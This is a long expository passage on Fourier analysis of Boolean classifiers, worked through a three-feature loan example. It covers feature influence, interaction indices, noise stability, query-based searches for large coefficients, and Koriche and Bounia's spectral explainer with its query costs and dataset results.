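This is why the bank's influences of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 also appear as the coefficients of x1, x2 and x3. If a feature only pushes the label down, its coefficient is minus its influence. In general, the absolute value of a feature's degree-1 coefficient is at most its influence, with equality exactly when the feature always pushes the label in the same direction.

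Parity is the opposite extreme. Each feature in x1x2x3 has influence 1, yet every degree-1 coefficient is zero. Heckel and colleagues use the two-feature version to distinguish sensitivity from what they call determinative power. Flipping x1 always changes x1x2, but someone who knows only x1 can't predict the product better than chance. A search that adds one feature at a time therefore has no evidence for which feature to pick, which is why Koriche and Bounia use hidden parities as a test.

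The degree-1 coefficient thus distinguishes the two classifiers from Mittal's notes, since it is 1 for a copied feature and 0 for a feature in the parity. It doesn't show how often real classifiers resemble parities. Heckel and colleagues studied Boolean models of gene regulation, where functions in which each input can push the output in only one direction are common. For these functions, they found a direct relation between influence and determinative power.

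### How far is a classifier from additive?

An additive function gives each feature a fixed effect, whatever the values of the other features, so its expansion has no terms above degree 1. The best additive approximation to a classifier, measured by average squared error, keeps the classifier's terms of degree 0 and 1, and its error is the energy of the remaining terms. For the bank, this approximation is −0.25 + 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.25x3, with an error of 1/4. The largest mistake is in row 4, where the approximation gives 0 and the true label is −1.

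However, every classifier that uses two or more features has some energy above degree 1, so such energy is not evidence of a complicated model. If a classifier were exactly additive, flipping feature i would always change its output by twice the feature's coefficient. Since a label can only change by 0 or 2, each coefficient would have to be 0, 1 or −1. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so at most one feature could have any effect. The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem, which O'Donnell presents, extends this result to classifiers with almost all their energy at degree 1, which must agree with a single feature, or its negation, on almost all inputs.

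Majority vote shows how much interaction can come from the cut-off alone. The vote of three features is

1/2·x1 + 1/2·x2 + 1/2·x3 − 1/2·x1x2x3,

so a quarter of its energy is at degree 3, although the rule merely adds up the votes and checks the sign. As the number of features grows, the degree-1 energy of majority vote approaches 2/π, or about 64%, and interactions account for the other 36%. An investigator who found this spectrum could not conclude that the model multiplies features together internally. The interactions are real, since the effect of one vote does depend on the others, but they arise when the model turns a score into a label.

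*Central Limit Theorem and Majority* (Bun, 2022) proves Chow's theorem, which states that if a classifier compares a weighted sum of binary features with a threshold, no other classifier has the same coefficients at degrees 0 and 1. The bank's rule is a classifier of this kind, since it approves exactly when 2x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 1. Its coefficients at those degrees, −0.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, therefore identify it completely, even though a quarter of the energy lies at higher degrees. This only works if we already know that the classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

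### Interaction indices from game theory

Game theorists reached the same quantities from the study of coalitions. Treat +1 as a player's presence and −1 as absence. The Banzhaf interaction index of a set S averages the difference of differences (or its higher-order version) over all coalitions of the other players. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) notes that for a single player it reduces to the Banzhaf power index, and traces the interaction index to a least-squares approximation like the additive one above. The index contains the same sum as the Fourier coefficient but divides it by a smaller number, so under the uniform distribution

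Banzhaf interaction index of S = 2^|S| · f̂(S).

This holds for labels of +1 and −1. If approval counts as 1 and denial as 0, as is usual for voting games, the factor is 2^(|S|−1) for any non-empty set. Income and debt then have an index of 0.5, debt and the guarantor have −0.5, and all three features together have −1. *SPEX* (2025), a method for explaining feature interactions in large language models, includes similar conversions from Fourier coefficients to Shapley interaction indices and several other indices.

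An interaction differs from the joint effect of a group. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) describes a Banzhaf *influence* index, which averages the effect of all the players in a set joining at once. With labels of 1 and 0, this index is +0.5 for debt and the guarantor, because going from neither advantage to both secures approval for the half of applicants with high incomes. The interaction index is −0.5, because either advantage alone would have been enough for these applicants.

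In *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*, Biswas and Sarkar (2021) compare three further definitions of a group's influence, which all agree for a single feature. The one they favour adds up the energy of every set that shares at least one feature with the group. This equals twice the probability that the label changes when we redraw the group's features at random. For debt and the guarantor it is 3/8, less than the sum of their separate influences, 1/2. The difference of 1/8 is the energy of the sets that contain both features, which the sum counts twice. Another definition includes only the energy of the sets that contain the whole group, but this can be zero even when the classifier uses those features. Ben-Or and Linial's definition is the probability that the other features leave the label undecided, which is 1/2 for debt and the guarantor.

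### The analysis of variance

Statisticians' version of the expansion is the analysis of variance, which splits the variation in an outcome into main effects of single factors and interactions between them. Herman and Doro (2026), in *Statistics of a multi-factor function from its Fourier transform*, point out that for binary factors this coincides with the Fourier transform when an experiment covers every combination of factors. The general form is the Hoeffding decomposition, which writes f as a sum of components f_S. The component for income, for example, is the average label at each income level minus the overall average. The average label is 0.5 for high incomes, −1 for low incomes and −0.25 overall, so the component is 0.75 for high incomes and −0.75 for low ones, which is the Fourier term 0.75x1.

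*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) states that if the features are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the Hoeffding component f_S(x) equals the Fourier term f̂(S)·χ_S(x) for every set S of features. The equality fails for other distributions, which a later section covers.

The component for a non-empty set S has variance f̂(S)², and the variance of the label is the sum of these over all non-empty sets, which is 15/16 for the bank. The Sobol index of S is its component's variance divided by the label's variance. A feature's first-order Sobol index is therefore its squared degree-1 coefficient divided by the label's variance, and its total Sobol index is its influence divided by the label's variance.

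| Feature | Influence | First-order Sobol index | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Debt | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Guarantor | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Debt's total index is four times its first-order index, because most of its effect depends on income or the guarantor. The first-order indices add up to 0.73, and interactions account for the remaining 0.27 of the variance.

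Dividing by the variance matters most when one label is rare. The previous section's rule on 20 bits outputs 1 unless every bit is 0, so each bit has a tiny influence. The variance is also tiny, and each bit's total Sobol index is about 0.5. The index is much larger than the influence because it measures the fraction of the variance that involves the bit, rather than how often flipping the bit changes the label.

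### Changing many features at once

Influence concerns one flip at a time, but errors in data can affect several features together. Suppose a clerk enters each of an applicant's features wrongly with probability δ, independently of the others. Let y be the resulting record and let ρ = 1 − 2δ. The noise stability of the classifier is the average of f(x)·f(y), and it has a simple formula:

Stab_ρ(f) = Σ_S ρ^|S| · f̂(S)².

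For one feature, the product of the true and recorded values is +1 with probability 1 − δ and −1 with probability δ, so it averages ρ. The errors are independent, so the corresponding average for a parity of |S| features is ρ^|S|. Products of different parities average zero as before. Since f(x)·f(y) is −1 exactly when the label changes,

Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(y) ] = 1/2 · ( 1 − Σ_S ρ^|S| · f̂(S)² ).

With a 10% error rate, ρ is 0.8. The table compares the bank with four other rules on three features.

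| Classifier | Energy at degrees 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total influence | Chance that 10% errors change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only if all three are +1 | 9/16, 3/16, 3/16, 1/16 | 0.75 | 6.8% |
| Copy one feature | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 10% |
| The bank | 1/16, 11/16, 3/16, 1/16 | 1.25 | 11.8% |
| Majority vote | 0, 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1.5 | 13.6% |
| Parity | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 24.4% |

High-degree terms are fragile because an error in any one of their features reverses their sign. A function is smooth if it changes little when a few bits flip, and *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) therefore links smoothness to coefficients that shrink as the degree rises. It also describes the hypothesis that neural networks learn the smoothest parts of a pattern first. If so, low-degree terms may account for much of what a trained network does, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular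 classifier.

For small error rates δ, the chance of a changed label is close to δ times the total influence, and it never exceeds that product. For the bank, the product is 12.5% and the actual chance is 11.8%. With many features, the product can be much larger than the actual chance. A majority vote of 1,001 features has a total influence of about 25, so at a 10% error rate the product is about 2.5, which is useless as an upper bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The actual chance that the errors reverse the vote is about 20%.

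## How are influences and coefficients estimated from queries to the classifier?

The loan table has only eight rows, so we could count everything exactly. A classifier with 100 binary features has about 10^30 possible inputs, and an investigator must work from a sample. For influence this is simple. Draw a random input and submit it, flip feature i and submit the result, and note whether the labels differ. After N such pairs, the fraction with different labels is an estimate of the influence of feature i. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, gives

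Pr[ |estimate − Inf_i(f)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²).

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This requires N = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 pairs. Halving the error requires four times as many pairs.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, so estimating one influence takes the same number of queries whether the classifier has 10 features or 10,000. To get all 100 estimates within 0.01 at once, we only need to raise N to about 41,500. Each random input can serve as the starting point for all 100 flips, so the total is about 4.2 million queries.

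Very small influences are still easy to miss. If flipping a feature changes the label for one input in a million, it takes about three million pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

A single Fourier coefficient is also easy to estimate, by averaging f(x)·χ_S(x) over random inputs. Each term is +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, so the range is twice as wide and the same accuracy takes four times as many inputs, or about 73,800. This number again does not depend on the number of features, as *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states in general form.

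### Finding the large coefficients

Estimating the whole spectrum is harder because we have to calculate a separate average for each of its 2^n coefficients. For a classifier with 100 features, that is 2^100 averages. Far fewer inputs are needed, because the same random inputs can be used for every average. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.5 million would be enough to estimate all the coefficients to within 0.01.

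Few coefficients can be large, because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. At most 1/θ² of them can have an absolute value of θ or more, which is at most 100 for θ = 0.1. Goldreich and Levin published a method for finding the large coefficients in 1989, and Kushilevitz and Mansour applied it to learning in 1993. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains that this method finds every parity that agrees with f on at least a fraction 1/2 + ε of inputs, and that these are the parities with coefficients of at least 2ε.

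The search sorts sets of features into buckets:

1. Start with all 2^n sets in one bucket.
2. Split the bucket in two, according to whether a set contains feature 1.
3. Estimate the energy of each new bucket, and discard any bucket whose estimate is below θ²/2.
4. Split the surviving buckets by the next feature and return to step 3. After the last feature, each bucket holds a single set.
5. Estimate the coefficient of each set that remains.

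A bucket that contains a coefficient of size θ has energy of at least θ², so the search keeps it if the estimates are accurate to within θ²/4.

Step 3 has to estimate the energy of a bucket without looking at the sets inside it, which may number 2^99. Suppose we have already split by the first p features. Each bucket then corresponds to a set A of these features, and contains A combined with every possible subset of the remaining features. Write an input as (u, v), where u holds the first p features and v, the suffix, holds the rest. Draw one random suffix v and two independent random beginnings, u and u′. Then

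energy of the bucket = E[ f(u, v)·χ_A(u) · f(u′, v)·χ_A(u′) ].

To see why, fix v and average f(u, v)·χ_A(u) over u. Every term of the Fourier expansion vanishes unless its features among the first p are exactly those in A. What remains is a function of the suffix,

h(v) = Σ_T f̂(A ∪ T)·χ_T(v),

where T runs over the subsets of the remaining features. By Parseval's identity, the average of h(v)² is the sum of the squared coefficients in the bucket. We can't estimate h(v)² by squaring one value of f(u, v)·χ_A(u), because that square is always 1. But the product of two independent values with the same v has the right average.

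This step requires query access because the investigator has to construct the pairs of inputs. With 100 features, the two inputs must agree on 99 of them after the first split, and two random inputs do so with probability 2^(−99).

Parseval's identity also limits how many buckets survive each stage. Buckets at the same stage don't overlap, so their energies add up to 1. If the estimates are accurate to within θ²/4, every surviving bucket has energy of at least θ²/4, so at most 4/θ² can survive. With 100 features and θ = 0.1, the search keeps at most 400 buckets per stage and examines at most 80,000 overall.

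### The search on the loan classifier

Take θ = 0.6, so that the search discards buckets with an energy below 0.18. The table uses the exact energies.

| Split by | Sets in the bucket | Energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All sets without income | 0.25 | Split |
| Income | All sets with income | 0.75 | Split |
| Debt | Empty set; guarantor | 0.125 | Discard |
| Debt | Debt; debt and guarantor | 0.125 | Discard |
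| Debt | Income; income and guarantor | 0.625 | Split |
| Debt | Income and debt; all three | 0.125 | Discard |
| Guarantor | Income | 0.5625 | Keep |
| Guarantor | Income and guarantor | 0.0625 | Discard |

To estimate the energy of the sets with income, we compare applicants who have the same debt and guarantor status but independently drawn incomes. For three of the four combinations of debt and guarantor status, the label matches the income, so the product in the formula is always +1. With high debt and no guarantor, the bank denies everyone, and the product averages 0. The overall average is 0.75, which is also the influence of income.

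The search returns 0.75x1, which is correct, because no other coefficient reaches 0.6. But the seven coefficients it leaves out hold 7/16 of the energy, and nothing in the result suggests that the bank considers debt or guarantors. With θ = 0.2, the search would have found all eight. (With three features it saves no work, as it examines eight buckets to avoid calculating eight coefficients.)

*Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) gives the usual guarantee that, with high probability, the list includes every coefficient of size θ or more and none below θ/2. This does not limit how much energy the small coefficients hold in total. In a majority vote of 101 features, no coefficient is larger than 0.08, so a search with θ = 0.2 should return an empty list. Flipping features one at a time would still show that each has an influence of 0.08. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation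 Spectroscopy* (2025), which applies the search to neural networks' internal representations, therefore relies on the spectrum being concentrated in a few large coefficients.

In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) use a version of the search to audit classifiers without reconstructing them. They use the large coefficients to calculate robustness, which they measure as the chance that random changes to an input alter its label, and group fairness, the difference between two groups' approval rates. The same coefficients can be used to calculate several such properties, but the results leave out any coefficients the search missed. Some properties can be estimated without a search. For example, under the uniform distribution, the difference in approval rates between two groups is the degree-1 coefficient of the feature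 that separates them.

### Features with several values

Koriche and Bounia extend the search to features with up to c values and to any product distribution in which every value has positive probability. They call the result the Integer Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm (IKM).

Parities work under the uniform distribution because the product of two different parities averages zero and the square of each averages 1. IKM constructs functions with the same two properties for each feature separately. Suppose applicants fall into three equally common age groups, which we number 0, 1 and 2. One suitable set of functions is

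| Age group | φ0 | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.22 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.71 |

Here φ1 captures a steady trend with age, and φ2 captures a difference between the middle group and the other two. IKM replaces each parity with a product of one function from each feature, using φ0 for features outside the set. There are up to c^n such products, and every classifier is a weighted sum of them. Parseval's identity still holds. The search is the same as before, except that each bucket splits into as many parts as the next feature has values. For a feature without a natural order, such as profession, the numbering is arbitrary, and renumbering can change individual coefficients but not the total energy of a given set of features.

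A few inputs with rare values can distort an ordinary average. If only 1% of applicants belong to some category, for example, one of the functions can be as large as 10 for them. The variance of each term is still at most 1, however rare the category, so IKM uses a median-of-means estimator, which divides the sample into b blocks of m inputs, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. With m = 64/θ⁴, Chebyshev's inequality shows that each block's average is off by more than θ²/4 with probability at most 1/4. The median can be off by that much only if at least half of the blocks are, which happens with probability at most e^(−b/8).

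If IKM draws new inputs for every bucket, it makes O((nc/θ⁶)·log(nc/(θδ))) queries, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. If it instead reuses the same inputs for all the buckets at a given stage, it makes exactly (2n + 1)·b·m queries, with two per sampled input at each of the n stages and one per input for the final coefficients.

### What the guarantee costs

Koriche and Bounia use the estimated spectrum to choose at most k features that nearly determine the label (the next section discusses this method). For an accuracy of ε, they set θ = (2ε/7)/c^(k/2). The table gives the budget for 20 binary features, subsets of up to 5 features, their usual ε of 0.35 and a 10% chance of failure.

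| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold θ | 0.1/2^2.5 | 0.0177 |
| Inputs per block, m | 64/θ⁴ | 655,360,000 |
| Allowed failure rate per estimate | 0.1·θ²/(8 × 20 × 2) | 1 in 10,240,000 |
| Blocks, b | 8·ln(10,240,000), rounded up | 130 |
| Total queries | 41 × 130 × 655,360,000 | 3.49 trillion |

In their experiments, Koriche and Bounia used blocks one hundredth of this size, which reduces the total to about 35 billion queries. A run on a credit dataset with 20 features took 41 minutes. They chose the reduction after testing on hidden parities, where 0.3% of the prescribed block size was enough to avoid failures in five runs. Parities are a favourable test because all their energy is in one coefficient, whereas a trained classifier may have many coefficients near the threshold.

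Twenty binary features have only about a million combinations, so an investigator could submit every one and calculate the spectrum exactly, with about 33,000 times fewer queries than even the reduced budget. Koriche and Bounia enumerate all the inputs to check their results. The search needs fewer queries than full enumeration only with 36 or more features under the reduced budget, or 43 or more under the prescribed one. Its advantage then grows quickly, because each extra binary feature doubles the number of combinations but adds only a few per cent to the budget.

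The accuracy setting is also loose. Global relevance always lies between 0.5 and 1, and the guarantee allows the chosen set's relevance to be up to 0.35 below that of the best set. Tightening this to 0.05 would raise the prescribed budget to about ten quadrillion queries, because the block size grows with 1/ε⁴. Larger subsets also require many more queries. In the experiments, each additional feature in the subset multiplied the number of queries by about 4.2, while going from 8 to 128 features in the classifier multiplied it by only 18.

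The number of queries is high partly because the method also works for features that are not binary or not evenly split. If all the features are binary and evenly split, the terms are never larger than 1, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that an ordinary average needs about a fifteenth as many inputs as the median of means. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) also describes an older algorithm for this case, by Bshouty and colleagues, that makes O((n/θ²)·log(n/(δθ))) queries. At the settings in the table, the expression inside the O is about 600,000, but the actual number of queries also depends on an unstated constant factor.

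### Regression on a list of parities

Another approach is to decide in advance which parities might matter. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2017) introduced one such method, Harmonica, for choosing the settings of machine-learning systems. Zhang, He and colleagues adapted it to explanations in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022). They apply it to versions of a single input with some features removed, but the same procedure works for a classifier with binary features.

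Harmonica draws T random inputs, collects their labels, and fits a weighted sum of the parities on a list C. It chooses the weights α_S that minimise

Σ_i ( Σ_{S in C} α_S·χ_S(x_i) − f(x_i) )² + λ·Σ_{S in C} |α_S|.

The second part is an ℓ1 penalty, which makes many of the weights exactly zero. With a large random sample, the parities are almost uncorrelated, so the penalty moves every weight towards zero by roughly the same amount, stopping if the weight reaches zero. If the amount is 0.1, the bank's coefficients for income and debt fall from 0.75 to 0.65 and from 0.25 to 0.15, respectively. If it is 0.3, only the coefficient for income stays nonzero.

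The required number of inputs grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so long lists need little extra data, but they need more computation. For 100 features, there are 166,751 parities of degree 3 or less and about 79 million of degree 5 or less, and the bound on Harmonica's running time grows with the square of the list's length.

Harmonica can't find a set that isn't on the list. If the classifier is x1x2x3 and the list stops at pairs, every weight should be close to zero. An investigator can detect this by testing the fitted sum on new random inputs. Apart from errors in the weights, the sum's average squared error equals the energy of the missing sets, which is 1 in this example. The error doesn't show which sets are missing.

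### Why random samples hide parities

With known methods, large sets of features are hard to find from random samples. Suppose a classifier's label is the parity of 10 out of 100 features. Every other parity has a coefficient of zero, so a guess with nine of the ten features right looks no better than a guess with none. Simple enumeration, which *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* takes as its starting point, would have to test about 17 trillion sets of ten. Faster methods exist for functions that depend on only k of n features, but according to Koriche and Bounia, the fastest still take time n^(αk) for some constant α below 1.

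If the classifier always matches the parity, Gaussian elimination is a shortcut that finds the hidden set from slightly more than 100 random inputs. When features and labels are written as 0s and 1s, each labelled input gives a linear equation whose unknowns represent whether each feature belongs to the set. Gaussian elimination solves these equations by adding and subtracting them.

This shortcut works only if exceptions are very rare, because elimination adds many equations together. If the label matches the parity for only 90% of inputs, the sum of 10 equations is correct about 55% of the time, and the sum of 50 only about 50.0007% of the time. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, puts the highest tolerable error rate somewhat below 1/n.

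Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise, and some cryptographic systems rely on its difficulty. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes the best known algorithm, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. It groups equations that agree on a block of coefficients and adds them within each group, which cancels the whole block at once. Repeating this isolates one unknown after adding only about √n equations, so the sum retains more information. But the algorithm needs 2^O(n/log n) equations to find enough that agree, and a similar amount of time. Lyubashevsky's variant needs only slightly more than n equations but takes longer, and nobody has improved on either result in over 20 years.

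The method still applies even though a classifier's departures from a parity are unlikely to be random. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that, for uniformly random inputs, known techniques reduce the case of adversarial errors to that of random errors. The resulting algorithm is still slow.

With queries, the same problem is easy. Suppose the exceptions are a random 10% of inputs. Flipping a feature in the hidden set changes the label 82% of the time, because the label changes unless exactly one of the two inputs is an exception. Flipping any other feature changes it only 18% of the time. A few hundred pairs per feature are enough to tell the two groups apart.

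Random walks give a learner more information than independent random samples but less control than queries. Each input in a walk is a small random change to the previous one, so the learner can see which changes alter the label. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) reviews results showing that parities, and other functions of a few features, are learnable from such walks. It also notes that these functions become much easier to learn from independent samples if the features take one value more often than the other. A parity is then usually correlated with its individual features, so a learner can start by looking for features that correlate with the label.

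### How many samples are enough?

These difficulties concern computing time, but the number of samples needed is often modest. *Nearly Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (2026) cites bounds by Haviv and Regev showing that O(ns·log s) random inputs are enough to exactly identify a classifier with s non-zero coefficients, and that any method needs at least on the order of s(n − log s).

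van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Tight L_∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, ask how many queries it takes to approximate a function closely on *every* input. They consider functions with values between −1 and 1 that have either a degree of at most d or at most s non-zero coefficients. The table shows how the number grows with n and s for a fixed degree, accuracy and confidence, ignoring logarithmic factors.

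| Type of function | Exact answers | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Degree at most d | n^d | n^(d+1) |
| At most s non-zero coefficients (s ≤ n if noisy) | ns | ns² |

Noise would matter if, for example, a classifier sometimes gave different labels to the same input. The lower bounds for noisy answers hold even if the investigator chooses each query based on previous answers. For sparse functions, the estimator that achieves the noisy bound approximates the coefficients of all 2^n parities and keeps the s largest, so it reduces the number of queries but not the running time.

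If we only need a small average error, then for a fixed degree the number of random samples needed grows only logarithmically with n. But an explanation with a small average error can still be very wrong on some inputs, and can even reverse the sign of every effect. For example, let f be the average of 400 features, each +1 or −1. Since f is usually close to zero, f and −f differ by only 0.1 in root-mean-square terms, but when all the features are +1, f is 1 and −f is −1.

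Both kinds of bound assume that the function is sparse or has low degree. A majority vote of many features meets neither condition, because every set with an odd number of features has a non-zero coefficient.

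## How much of a classifier's behaviour can a few features account for?

A search of the spectrum can return hundreds of coefficients, and the strict explanation from the first section usually lists almost every feature. Neither is easy to read. A shorter explanation names at most k features, with k no larger than about five, but these features won't always determine the label. To choose them, we need a measure of how close they come to determining it.

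Koriche and Bounia use the global relevance of a set of features K. It compares a random input x with a second input z, drawn from the same distribution but only from inputs that agree with x on every feature in K. The global relevance of K is the probability that x and z have the same label, and the relevance error is the probability that their labels differ.

When K = {income} in the loan example, two low-income applicants always get the same label, because the bank denies them both. The bank approves three quarters of high-income applicants, so two of them get the same label with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. Half of all applicants have high incomes, so the relevance of income is (1 + 5/8)/2 = 0.8125.

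### Relevance as energy

Under a product distribution, the spectrum gives the relevance of every set of features at once:

relevance of K = 1/2 · ( 1 + Σ_{S inside K} f̂(S)² ).

The sum is the energy of all the sets that lie entirely inside K, including the empty set.

Koriche and Bounia's proof is short, and simplest under the uniform distribution. The product f(x)·f(z) is +1 if the labels agree and −1 if they differ, so the relevance is (1 + E[f(x)·f(z)])/2. Now fix x and average f(z) over all the inputs z that agree with x on K. If S lies inside K, then χ_S(z) equals χ_S(x), so this term of the Fourier expansion doesn't change. If S contains a feature outside K, that feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the term averages zero. The average of f(z) is therefore

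f_K(x) = Σ_{S inside K} f̂(S)·χ_S(x).

Finally, we average f(x)·f_K(x) over x. Each term contributes f̂(S)·E[f(x)·χ_S(x)] = f̂(S)². The same argument works for other product distributions, with IKM's functions in place of parities.

The table applies the formula to the bank. Its last column shows how often a reader would be right if they knew an applicant's values for the features in K and always guessed the more common label among applicants with those values.

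| Features in K | Energy inside K | Global relevance | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | 0.53125 | 0.625 |
| Debt (or guarantor) | 2/16 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| Debt and guarantor | 4/16 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Income | 10/16 | 0.8125 | 0.875 |
| Income and debt (or guarantor) | 12/16 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relevance and accuracy are different goals. Learning an applicant's debt as well as their income doesn't improve the best guess, which is right for 87.5% of applicants either way, but it raises the relevance because it confines all the uncertainty to applicants with high incomes and high debt. Still, the two measures can't differ by much. If the best guess is wrong with probability e, the relevance error lies between e and 2e(1 − e).

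The first row, where K is empty, is the baseline. Two random applicants often get the same label, especially if one label is rare. If a classifier approves 95% of applicants, for example, the empty set already has a relevance of 0.905. A high relevance for other sets therefore means little until we compare it with the baseline.

A list of features also doesn't show how the classifier uses them. Readers can see this from the function f_K, which gives the average label for each combination of values in K. For income, f_K is −0.25 + 0.75x1, or 0.5 for high incomes and −1 for low ones. For five binary features, it has 32 values, which would fit in a small table next to the explanation.

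### What one more feature adds

By the energy formula, adding feature i to K raises the relevance by half the total energy of the sets that contain i and no other features outside K. Adding debt raises the relevance of the empty set by 1/32, that of {income} by 1/16 and that of {income, guarantor} by 1/8. The last increase is half of debt's influence. Under the uniform distribution, leaving any one feature out of an otherwise complete list lowers the relevance by half that feature's influence.

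The gain from adding a feature to K never shrinks as K grows, because a larger K contains more of the sets that count towards that gain. This property, called supermodularity, is the opposite of diminishing returns. It makes it harder to choose features one at a time, because a feature may add nothing at first and a great deal later.

### The spectral explainer

Koriche and Bounia's algorithm, the spectral explainer, looks for the most relevant set of at most k features in three steps:

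1. Run the IKM search to estimate the large Fourier coefficients.
2. Calculate each feature's restricted influence, which is the estimated energy of the sets that contain the feature and have at most k members. Drop every feature whose restricted influence is below a threshold.
3. Try every set of at most k remaining features and return the one with the most estimated energy inside it.

Only the first step queries the classifier.

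Ordinary influence would be a poor guide in the second step because it includes interactions among more features than the explanation can include. Suppose a classifier has twelve features. If the first is +1, the classifier returns the second, and otherwise it returns the parity of the other ten. All twelve features have an influence of 1/2, but the best pair is the first two, with a relevance of 0.75. Any pair from the other ten has a relevance of 0.5. For k = 2, the restricted influence is 1/4 for the first feature, 1/2 for the second and zero for the rest.

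Dropping features below the threshold loses little energy. Suppose the best set K contains some of these features, and we remove them. The lost energy belongs to the subsets of K that contain at least one removed feature. These subsets have at most k members, so the restricted influence of each removed feature they contain includes their energy. We remove at most k features, so if the threshold is ε′/k, the total loss is less than ε′.

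The guarantee follows from adding up the errors. A set of k features, each with at most c values, has at most c^k coefficients. The search estimates each coefficient to within ε′/c^(k/2), so its estimate of the set's energy is off by at most 3ε′. This error can occur for both the best set and the returned set, and dropping features adds at most another ε′, for a total of at most 7ε′. Relevance is half the energy plus a constant, so setting ε′ = 2ε/7 ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned set's relevance is within ε of the best possible.

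The third step stays manageable because few features can have a large restricted influence. At most 63k²/(8ε) features remain, however many the classifier has. For k = 5 and ε = 0.35, this limit is 562, which would still leave hundreds of billions of sets to try. The limit had no effect in the experiments on real data, where the classifiers had at most 20 features and therefore at most 21,700 sets of up to five.

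The usual ε of 0.35 is very loose for an error that can't exceed 0.5. For the bank, the best pair of features has an error of 0.125, so the guarantee allows any error up to 0.475. An explanation with no features has an error of 0.469 and would satisfy the guarantee. Any argument for using the algorithm therefore has to be based on how it performs in practice.

### Tests with planted interactions

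Koriche and Bounia compare the spectral explainer with greedy selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the relevance error. The method estimates this error from 5,000 fresh inputs per candidate and stops when it has k features or when no addition reduces the error.

They designed a classifier with 16 features, the Synergy Trap, to expose the weakness of this approach. One feature is a distractor. If its value is 1, the label is always +1, and otherwise the label is the parity of k − 1 other features. In our notation, with d for the distractor and S for the parity's features,

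f = 1/2 + 1/2·d + 1/2·χ_S − 1/2·d·χ_S.

Each of the four terms has an energy of 1/4. With no features, the error is 3/8. Adding the distractor lowers it to 1/4. The error then stays at 1/4 until all the features in S are added too, when it falls to zero.

The spectral explainer found the complete set in all 40 runs. Greedy selection chose the distractor and then stopped, ending with an error of 1/4 in 28 of the 30 runs with k of 3 or more. Forcing it to continue would not have helped much, since it would have had to guess the next feature, and for k = 3 only 2 of the 15 remaining features are right.

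The results for plain parities were similar. The spectral explainer succeeded in all 130 runs, while greedy selection succeeded in 7 of the 120 runs where the parity had at least two features. In another test, the label differed from a three-feature parity on 5% of inputs. The spectral explainer made no mistakes in 600 runs, and greedy selection found the best set in about 2% of them.

These tests show that greedy selection can miss interactions, but a method that uses far fewer queries would also have passed them. In the Synergy Trap, the distractor and every feature in S have an influence of 1/2, and all other features have none. Flipping each feature in 20 random inputs would take 640 queries and almost certainly reveal all the influential features. The spectral explainer used at least 40 million queries in each of its experiments. Its advantage over ranking by influence should appear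 when interactions are too large to fit in the explanation, as in the twelve-feature example, but the tests planted no interactions that large.

### Nine real datasets

The tests on real data used nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features each. Koriche and Bounia made every feature binary, for instance by splitting numeric features at the median, and trained a small neural network on each dataset. They drew inputs from a product distribution based on how common each value was in the data. Because there were so few features, they could find the best feature set of each size by enumeration and compare both methods with it.

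| Dataset | Features | Error with 3 features | Error with 5, spectral | Error with 5, greedy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 16 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 8 | 0.158 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Adult | 11 | 0.124 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Breast Cancer | 8 | 0.139 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 0.138 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Heart Disease | 11 | 0.288 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
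| Mushroom | 20 | 0.235 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Credit-G | 20 | 0.247 | 0.217 | 0.221 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 9 | 0.326 | 0.249 | 0.254 |

How much five features can explain varies a lot between datasets. On breast cancer, the error of 0.080 means the best guess from five features would match the network on 92% to 96% of inputs. On tic-tac-toe, where the error is 0.249, it would match on only 75% to 85%, even though five features are more than half of the dataset's features. Bank Marketing has the lowest error largely because the network nearly always gives the same label, which puts most of its energy on the empty set.

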